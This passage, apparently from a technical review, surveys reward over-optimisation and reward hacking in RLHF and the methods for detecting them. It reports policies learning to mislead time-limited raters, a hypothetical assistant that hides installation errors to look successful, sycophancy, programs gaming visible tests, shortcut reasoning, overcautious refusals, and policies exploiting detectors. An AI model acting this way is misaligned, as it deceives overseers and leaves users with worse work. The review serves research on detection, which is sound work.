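Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model itself. The score is then a weighted sum of features,

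r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

where x is again the prompt, zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Anyone can read off how much each feature adds to a score. Changing wᵢ changes the scores of the texts that activate feature i and no others, so the feature's effect on the score is known exactly. The drawback is that a developer has to train the reward model in this form from the start.

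In both methods, the name of a feature is much less certain than its activation. The top-ranked feature in *SAFER* has a score of +0.59, which by the formula means it is more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. The feature may respond to answers that discuss harm in order to refuse, or the reported score may be missing a minus sign. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues present a feature for calculations and programming, but two of its three example texts end with a boxed final answer, so the feature could partly be detecting that format. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in whether the answer is boxed could settle this.

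### Features that predict the score without causing it

A cheaper kind of audit looks for statistical patterns in answers that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used 160,800 pairs of dialogues that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the data was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler features" that a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted the equation

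r(t) = αᵢ + Σ β_τ · t(τ) + error

where t is a dialogue from pair i, t(τ) is 1 if it has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and αᵢ absorbs whatever the two dialogues in the pair share. The coefficient β_τ, which they call the feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds while the other listed features stay the same.

In an older DeBERTa reward model, the imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the version trained without this data and 2.09 in the version trained with it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the data therefore moved the model towards the intended values, but the model still clearly rewarded eloquence, a spoiler feature.

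Revel and colleagues also found that the trained reward model disagreed with the human labels on 26% of pairs. Some of these labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times.

Like the conditional definition of relevance, an imprint holds only the listed features fixed, so a reward for some unlisted quality can show up as a reward for eloquence. The spoiler label can also mislead, because the 17 features include breaking privacy and sexually explicit content, which a reward model meant to teach harmlessness should respond to. To test the imprints by intervention, Revel and colleagues rewrote dialogues in a more positive tone and found that this often made the model disagree more with the human labels.

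A correlation between length and reward can be misleading. Fein and colleagues found that the smallest Skywork model's scores had a correlation of 0.465 with length on the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, but the model's accuracy fell by 12 points when they lengthened correct mathematics solutions. Longer answers in the benchmark were probably better on average, while added words alone lowered the score. Some of the contrast could also be due to subject matter, because the two results come from different kinds of question.

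In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separate finding candidate features from testing whether a text classifier, a network that assigns labels to texts, uses them. A language model first proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for a particular word. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. An editor then removes each pattern from the text while preserving its meaning, and a feature counts as used only if the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls on average.

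On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier called BERT used nine of ten candidate features, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used six. On a sentiment task, the classifier used none of the candidates, even though their correlations had replicated statistically. Ravuru and Srivastava also found patterns in the preference data of RewardBench 2, but they ran only the statistical steps on that data, so it is not yet known whether any reward model uses those patterns.

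### Edits that change more than one feature

Counterfactual pairs avoid this confusion only if the edit changes nothing else that matters, which is hard to achieve in ordinary text. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate a length edit with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that people should exercise "for at least 30 minutes daily" and mentions cortisol, so it also contains more information and more jargon.

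Their example of vagueness has a similar problem, because the specific answer is continuous prose while the vague one looks like a list of labelled points. The reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for lists. Rewriting twice does not remove this error, because the rewrites may add and remove the list along with the vagueness. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

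He and colleagues describe an edit meant to make an answer to "Why can cattle fly?" more direct. The original answer was muddled and seemed to suggest that cattle have wings. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also made the answer much clearer about the facts, which a good reward model should reward.

Two language models rated how well such edits left everything else unchanged, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. This is encouraging, although one of the raters was the model that had made the edits. A useful second check would be to measure simple features of both versions, such as the number of words and list markers, and discard pairs in which a feature that should have stayed fixed has changed.

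Fixed phrases are easier to control than free rewrites. When Fein and colleagues put the same hedge before every answer, they knew exactly what had changed. But their result applies most directly to that phrase, and a reward model might score a careful explanation of what is uncertain quite differently. Free rewriting covers more of the ways people express a feature, but gives less control over what else changes. Using both methods on the same feature would help, since they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Even then, the audit covers only the answers tested, and a policy trained on the reward may write very different ones.

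## What happens when a policy is trained on such a reward?

Training on a flawed reward usually helps at first, because most features that raise the learned reward also correlate with quality. With more training, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward levels off and then falls. Researchers call training past this peak over-optimisation. Over-optimisation starts before reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because a policy can lose much of its gain in true reward and still be better than the reference policy.

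### How summaries got better and then worse

Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen in 2020 with an early version of their reward model. They trained several policies with PPO, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while raters' preference for the summaries fell, and eventually raters tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

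One over-optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the reference policy. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". The policy used nearly the same phrases for posts about gymnastics, old scars and a rent dispute between roommates. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, so the policy kept some of the content that raters wanted but added text that only the reward model scored highly.

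The pleas for help may have come from a reward model that gave higher scores to summaries that asked for advice. In a later test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The smaller of their final reward models scored the summary with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and a summary of such a post should probably include the question. But the over-optimised policy was trained on an earlier reward model, so this explanation is a guess.

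Over-optimisation can also happen with rewards that aren't learned. The team also ran best-of-N with ROUGE, an older metric that counts how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### Formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured such curves in detail, using their gold reward model as the true reward. In most experiments they trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. They measured distance from the reference policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the reference policy's true reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

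best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate very close to the reference policy.

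Setting the slope to zero gives the position of each peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The KL divergence is d², so best-of-N loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence where the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 7.4 times. The policy is worse than the reference policy only beyond that point.

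Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. The peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

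Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the true reward, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Using a larger policy did not noticeably worsen over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between learned and true reward was also about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately exploiting the reward model could break the pattern.

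Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N at the same learned reward, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human raters judged PPO and best-of-N summaries about equally good when their average learned rewards were equal.

### Why does the true reward fall?

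Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward r is the true reward R plus independent noise Z, where R and Z are both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the average true reward of answers with a given score is

E[ R | r ] = r · Var(R) / ( Var(R) + Var(Z) )

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, answers that score 2 points above average are only 1 point better. The reward model overestimates the gain, but choosing higher-scoring answers never makes the answers worse.

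A harmless spurious feature, such as the length bonus in the earlier examples, similarly wastes some of the optimisation but doesn't lower the true reward unless the extra length does damage.

For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers for which longer is better. It learns to score longer answers higher in every case, so the policy keeps adding words past the point where they help. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They think errors of this kind account for most of β, although they did not test this separately. Their argument covers only noise that is normally distributed or stays within narrow limits, so noise with occasional extreme values could also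 cause a fall.

### Measurements on newer methods and models

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so these results do not favour either formula. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only problem.

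Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of N answers to new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average true reward at any N.

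More data of the same kind evidently raises the peak, but very slowly. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this quantity from 2.5 to 3.6, and another gain of that size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, and that formula gives 150 million.

Aouad and colleagues derive this pattern from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

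σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K is well above log(pM), moving further from the reference policy can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to say which of the remaining answers are better.

The proof does not fully explain the experiment. If true rewards are independent, comparing two answers gives no information about a third. But none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so the reward models must have learned something general about good answers. The theory and experiment may match for a different reason.

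The experiment also reports the height of the true reward's peak but not how far the reward falls afterwards. A developer without the true reward could not pick the best N in this way. Aouad and colleagues approximated the KL-penalised optimum by reweighting answers they had already sampled, rather than by training policies with reinforcement learning. This gave nearly the same pattern as best-of-N.

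### Mistakes that raters share

Raters disliked the "pls halp" summaries, so a developer who showed them to raters would have noticed the problem. The same check would reveal formatting that a reward model scores more highly than people do. In both cases, the learned reward r differs from the raters' preferences h.

The problem is harder to notice when raters prefer the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. In such cases, raters' approval h rises with the learned reward, while the true reward R may be falling. Experiments with gold reward models can't show this, because R and h are identical in them.

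Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the case of raters who see only part of what a policy did. Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true return. The rater sees only o(s), which might be a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each possible course of events s′ is. The rater then judges the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

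where the sum runs over all s′. If raters otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model, even unlimited comparisons teach the reward model G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant. Training then favours whatever looks best in the log.

The rater overestimates the policy by max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and underestimates it by max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures. They measure both against π*, a policy that is optimal for the true return. They call π* the reference policy, but it is different from π_ref, the policy before optimisation.

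- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the policy more than they overestimate π*, and it looks better to them than π* does.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the policy less than they underestimate π*, but its true return is lower than that of π*.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly optimal and π* does not look best to them. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than π* but is worse, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate than π*, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

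Their example of deceptive inflation is a software assistant that installs a program and can hide any error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, with these returns:

| Outcome | True return | What the rater sees | Return the rater infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Failure with errors shown | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Failure with errors hidden | −8 | Nothing | −0.8 |

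The last figure assumes that a rater who sees nothing thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which has a return of 0. Showing errors earns 1 point on average, and the rater estimates this correctly. Hiding them earns −1 but appears to earn 2.6, so the assistant learns to hide them. Raters who thought a hidden failure was more likely than not would prevent this, because showing errors would look better to them.

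In the example of overjustification, a successful installation normally produces no message. The assistant can print a long log that proves it succeeded, but the user would rather not read it. If raters tend to take silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the task, the assistant learns to print the log every time. Raters then judge the work more accurately, but the user is worse off.

In small simulations of both examples, the trained assistant switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted. The raters were simulated and the assistant had only a few options, so the result mainly confirms the calculations. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on raters' beliefs and requires no intent to deceive.

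Developers who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs, but some ambiguity might remain. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so comparisons determine only an average of the returns in these two cases. A reward that strongly favours success with errors hidden can therefore fit the judgements perfectly.

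### Do trained policies mislead real raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human raters who had limited time. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests.

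For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a general reward model, which was trained on votes from a public chatbot website, and another with a reward model made for the task. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

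Raters approved more answers after training, but accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the policies got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
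| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Some incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote, and the code was more tangled, which made errors harder to find by reading. In the question-answering task, the trained policies still invented evidence, but raters found it more convincing. Policies trained directly on correctness did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

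Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the training program had cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens down to a few hundred. GPT-4o classified around 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the passage. When they ran the original setup themselves, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

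Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near chance (50%).

They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. So the new language model or the reasoning step must have made some difference, but they didn't test the two separately.

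Raters did approve more of the original policies' wrong answers. But those policies usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models had no passage to check the answers against, so training could do little except make the arguments sound better. This is an extreme version of the situation Lang and colleagues describe, and it gives no good estimate of how often ordinary training misleads raters. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would find the corrected policy's remaining wrong answers more convincing than before.

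The programming result is better supported, although the cuts affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was harder to check. Nobody has repeated the training without the cuts and the length limit. The result is still reasonable evidence that a policy rewarded for passing the kind of simple tests that raters use can learn to get real raters to accept incorrect programs. It is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human judgements, because the reward was a fixed pair of tests.

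## How can the failure be noticed while a policy is training?

During training, a developer can track the average learned reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy with almost no extra computation, but neither measures whether the answers are improving.

The earlier table of 100 reference answers illustrates this because accuracy and length are symmetric in it, with 60% of the accurate answers being long and 60% of the long answers being accurate. Suppose one reward model gives 1 point for accuracy and another gives 1 point for length. With β = 0.5, optimising for either reward raises its average from 0.5 to 0.88 and moves the policy 0.33 nats from the reference policy. But 88% of the answers are accurate after optimising for accuracy, compared with only 58% after optimising for length.

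In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels and used the result to train two reward models of equal size, an ordinary one and their own, also called InfoRM. Late in policy training against the ordinary model, the learned reward and KL divergence rose while the gold score fell. With InfoRM, all three rose.

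A developer can also ask people or a strong language model to compare the latest answers with the reference policy's. This measures quality more directly, but people are slow and expensive, and a language model has its own biases. Comparing the proportions of irrelevant features requires labels for the relevant ones. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs they can compute from the networks themselves.

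### Distance from the reference policy's answers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to answers unlike the reward model's training data, as Gao and colleagues do. If so, unfamiliar answers are a warning sign. But an answer can be unfamiliar in many harmless ways, so how well a detector works depends on how it represents answers.

InfoRM compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and computes the reward from that code. Training pushes the code to keep information that predicts raters' choices and drop the rest. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of a trained policy's answers were "hacked", a label that applies here to single answers, not to the policy's average true reward. Most of the answers it labeled hacked had codes far from those of the reference policy's answers.

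The 2024 paper turned this into a number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), in three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters with similar codes, and average the codes in each cluster Cᵢ to get its centre.
2. Find the distance dᵢ from that centre to the nearest answer by the reference policy.
3. Add up the distances, weighted by the number of answers in each cluster, |Cᵢ|.

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

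For example, 1,000 answers in one cluster at a distance of 0.1 give a CSI of 100. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 590.

When Miao and colleagues trained a policy on an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower for a policy trained on InfoRM. The jump coincided with outliers appearing in plots of the codes, but that is close to what the index measures by definition. The jump is weaker evidence that the index marks the point where quality starts to fall. They also acknowledge that the warning comes with some delay and that computing the index requires generating answers to a set of test prompts.

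The CSI has no natural threshold, because it grows with the number of answers and the scale of the codes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a statistical test. They calculate the Mahalanobis distance of each answer's code s from the reference policy's answers:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

μ is the average code of the reference policy's answers, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those codes, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula measures distance relative to that variation. If codes have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 is unremarkable in the first direction but extreme in the second. On one combination of model and prompts, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from the rest, while straight-line distance and the angle between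 codes failed to separate them.

If the reference codes follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The chance that a reference answer lies at least as far out is then

p = 1 − F_d(D²)

where F_d is the cumulative distribution function. With 128 dimensions, a typical distance is about 11.3 and only 1% of reference answers lie beyond 13.0. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the trained policy's answers with p below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

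Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 sets of prompts. In every combination of model and prompt set, hacked answers lay far from the reference policy's answers, while the trained policy's other answers stayed close to them. With ordinary reward models, the MOP was low early in training and later rose sharply. On two sets of prompts, they also used the MOP to decide when to stop training. As judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy beat the starting policy more often than a policy trained with a KL penalty did.

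The paper gives only a nominal error rate, under which the test should flag 1% of the reference policy's answers. The real rate is probably higher because the method first discards reference answers far from the average. This makes the rest look more like a normal distribution, but it also reduces the measured variation. The paper plots the separation between hacked and normal answers but doesn't count false alarms or misses.

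Even a low rate of false alarms matters when hacked answers are rare. If 2% of answers are hacked, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others, about a third of the flagged answers are false alarms.

GPT-4's labels also cover only fairly obvious failures. GPT-4 marked an answer as hacked if the answer severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. One such answer, about Christmas traditions, ended with a long string of repeated good wishes. A test that catches these failures might still miss flattery or a confidently stated mistake.

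The method also requires training an InfoRM, although the policy can learn from a different reward model. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

### Recovering the reward from behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the policy's behaviour instead of the reward model. Like DPO, they run the formula for the KL-penalised optimum in reverse, reading the reward from the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Someone who has both networks can calculate this ratio directly, but IR3 needs only sampled answers. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the trained policy with K answers from the reference policy. It then trains a new network to pick out the trained policy's answer. The network gives each answer a score g, and the probability it assigns to answer i is

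exp(g(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(g(x, yⱼ))

where the sum runs over all K + 1 answers. The correct probability is proportional to π(yᵢ | x)/π_ref(yᵢ | x), because every other factor is the same for all the candidates. The best possible scores therefore equal r/β plus a constant for each prompt, and nobody has to calculate Z(x).

In the earlier example with β = 0.5, a length bonus of 0.5 raised the share of long answers among accurate ones from 60% to 80%. A perfectly trained network would therefore score a long accurate answer 1 point (the bonus divided by β) above a short accurate one. IR3 in effect automates the comparison of proportions, without anyone having to list the features in advance.

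The scores alone don't explain what the policy has learned to favour, so the next step splits them into readable features. The network's last layer computes a weighted sum of its activations. A sparse autoencoder that rewrites those activations as a few active features therefore also splits the score:

g(x, y) ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y) + c

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, ωᵢ is its fixed weight in the score, and c is a constant. The autoencoder's training loss also penalises errors in the reconstructed score, which favours features that affect the score.

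Beigi and colleagues then use a small set of known hacked answers to find the suspicious features. For each feature, they calculate

Hᵢ = (average of ωᵢfᵢ on hacked answers − average of ωᵢfᵢ overall) / standard deviation overall

A feature is flagged if it raises the score of hacked answers on average and has an Hᵢ above 2. For instance, a feature that adds 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has an Hᵢ of 3 if it adds 1.1 points to hacked answers.

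This comparison is flawed because the hacked answers are chosen partly for their high learned reward, so features that rightly raise the score may also be unusually active in them. Comparing the hacked answers with good answers that score equally high would be a fairer test.

Beigi and colleagues tested IR3 on three kinds of failure: over-optimisation in a synthetic setting, excessive length and over-cautious refusals. The recovered reward correlated at 0.89 or higher with what they call the ground-truth reward, apparently the one used in training. Policies trained on the recovered reward won within 2 percentage points of half their comparisons with the original policies.

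The reported precision for detecting hacked answers is above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged answers were hacked. The reported AUROC, the chance that a random hacked answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, is 0.86–0.91. Using the learned reward itself as the suspicion score gave 0.58–0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. These results are good for failures that the developer already has examples of, but less reassuring about unknown failures, because the recovered reward could still get a rare feature badly wrong despite an overall correlation of 0.89.

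Beigi and colleagues warn that several rewards can explain the same policy, but this ambiguity is mostly harmless for a chatbot that answers once. A bigger practical concern is that the recovered reward can include habits that came from the training algorithm rather than the reward model, because real policies are not exactly optimal. IR3 is also designed for finished policies. A developer could run it on checkpoints saved during training, but would need to train a new network for each one.

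### An auditor for every answer

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researchers, describes a faster detector that runs during training. The detector is a small network, called the auditor, trained on the activations in the reward model's last hidden layer. For each answer, it outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuinely good.

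The good examples are winning answers from the preference data, which the researchers also check against a direct measure of task success. The bad examples come from a second policy, trained to get both a high learned reward and a high A. The auditor keeps learning from this policy's new answers.

Some of the second policy's high-scoring answers really are good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose the bad ones. They compare each new answer with a winner and a loser for the same prompt and calculate

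S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the new answer's reward exceeds the winner's, divided by the reward gap between winner and loser. If the new answer doesn't score higher than the winner, G is zero. C is the cosine of the angle, in the reward model's activations, between the step from loser to winner and the step from loser to new answer. Suppose the loser scores 1, the winner 2 and the new answer 4, so G = 2. If the two steps point in the same direction, C = 1 and S = 0. If they are at right angles, C = 0 and S = 2, and the new answer becomes a likely example of a bad answer.

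This rule can produce both false negatives and false positives. If the winner is longer than the loser, length may be part of the step between them, so a new answer with even more padding could lie in the same direction and go unlabeled. An answer that is better than the winner in some new way could get the label by mistake.

Once trained, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers:

r_gated = r · A^γ

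where γ sets how strict the reduction is. With γ = 1, an answer with a reward of 4 and an A of 0.1 gets 0.4. But a learned reward has no natural zero, and an answer with a reward of −4 would rise to −0.4. The formula only penalises suspicious answers whose rewards are positive, so its effect depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

Beigi and colleagues tested the auditor with three language models. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured sycophancy by whether the policy keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming by the share of programs that GPT-4 classified as exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

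| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length (tokens) | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the second policy's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model is the most useful comparison. It learned from the same kind of bad answers, so the auditor's advantage probably comes from checking answers during training, not just from better data. Helpfulness also stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. But nearly a fifth of the programs still gamed the tests, almost five times the rate of the reference policy, so the auditor must have missed many of these programs or penalised them too weakly.

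These figures describe policies trained with the auditor's help, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it classifies single answers. Feeding a detector's output back into the reward also rewards the policy for exploiting the detector's errors. Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor at this stage. They argue that because it was trained against a policy optimised to evade it, it is robust to the milder pressure of ordinary optimisation. That is plausible for the kinds of evasion that policy found. But in the robot-feeding experiments described earlier, a policy apparently exploited a fixed network meant to keep it near the training data.

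### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for reward hacking inside the policy. They study policies that write out their reasoning before answering and earn reward if a program marks the final answer correct. Such a policy can take a shortcut to the right answer and still write reasoning that looks sound.

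The method, GRIFT, asks how the policy's network would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. It adds small sets of adjustable numbers φ, called adapters, to the five layers where the network's internal representation changes most. It then calculates the gradient

∇_φ [ −log π(y | x) ]

where y is the reasoning and answer. A random projection compresses this long list of numbers, and rescaling gives every result the same length. The outcome is the answer's fingerprint.

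GRIFT then divides the fingerprints into two clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means. Someone inspects the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the shortcuts. In the experiments, a strong language model did this in place of a human expert. The score for any other answer depends on its squared distances d_hack and d_normal from the two centres:

score = exp(−d_hack) / ( exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_normal) )

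Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming problems with a disguised hint in the prompt, and on multiple-choice logic problems, where guessing can earn reward. For the tasks with hints, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted an answer as a shortcut if the policy succeeded with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one. For the logic problems, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

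They report F1, which is high only if a detector catches most shortcuts and few of its flags are false alarms. If the two error rates are equal, an F1 of 80% means that one in five flagged answers is fine and one in five shortcuts goes unnoticed.

| Method | Logic problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | about 80% | about 80% |
| TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the policy can already answer | about 60% | about 60% |
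| A language model that reads the reasoning | about 40% | about 10% |

On the mathematics problems, GRIFT also detected shortcuts at the earliest checkpoints tested, when the other two methods reached at most 53% and 43%. GRIFT did worse once more than 90% of answers were shortcuts, because k-means tends to form clusters of similar size. It should also do worse when shortcuts are very rare, which is when an early warning would be most valuable. The two clusters might then differ in some other way, such as the type of problem, and the inspection would have to reveal this.

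None of these rewards came from a reward model trained on human judgements. With a learned reward, the fault is often in the answer itself, such as padding, and the policy may not have used a hidden shortcut to reach it. It is unknown whether the fingerprints of padded answers form a separate cluster.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels | Access to a network's internals | Reference policy |
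|---|---|---|---|
| CSI and MOP | None to run | A specially trained reward model | Sample answers |
| IR3 | A small set of known hacked answers | Only the new network that it trains | Sample answers |
| Auditor | Preference pairs and a direct measure of success | The reward model | Starting point for training, not needed to score answers |
| GRIFT | 16 inspected answers per cluster | The policy | Not needed |

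An outsider who can only collect answers from two versions of a chatbot could use IR3, but not the other methods. A developer has everything listed in the table, except perhaps the labels. MOP is then the easiest method to start with, because it doesn't require examples of the failure. The auditor and IR3 can be more specific, but only about failures that resemble their examples.

No published study has compared all four methods on the same policies. Their main reported scores also use different metrics, so IR3's AUROC of 0.9 does not show that it is more accurate than GRIFT, which has an F1 of 80%.

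### Is an unusual answer always a bad one?

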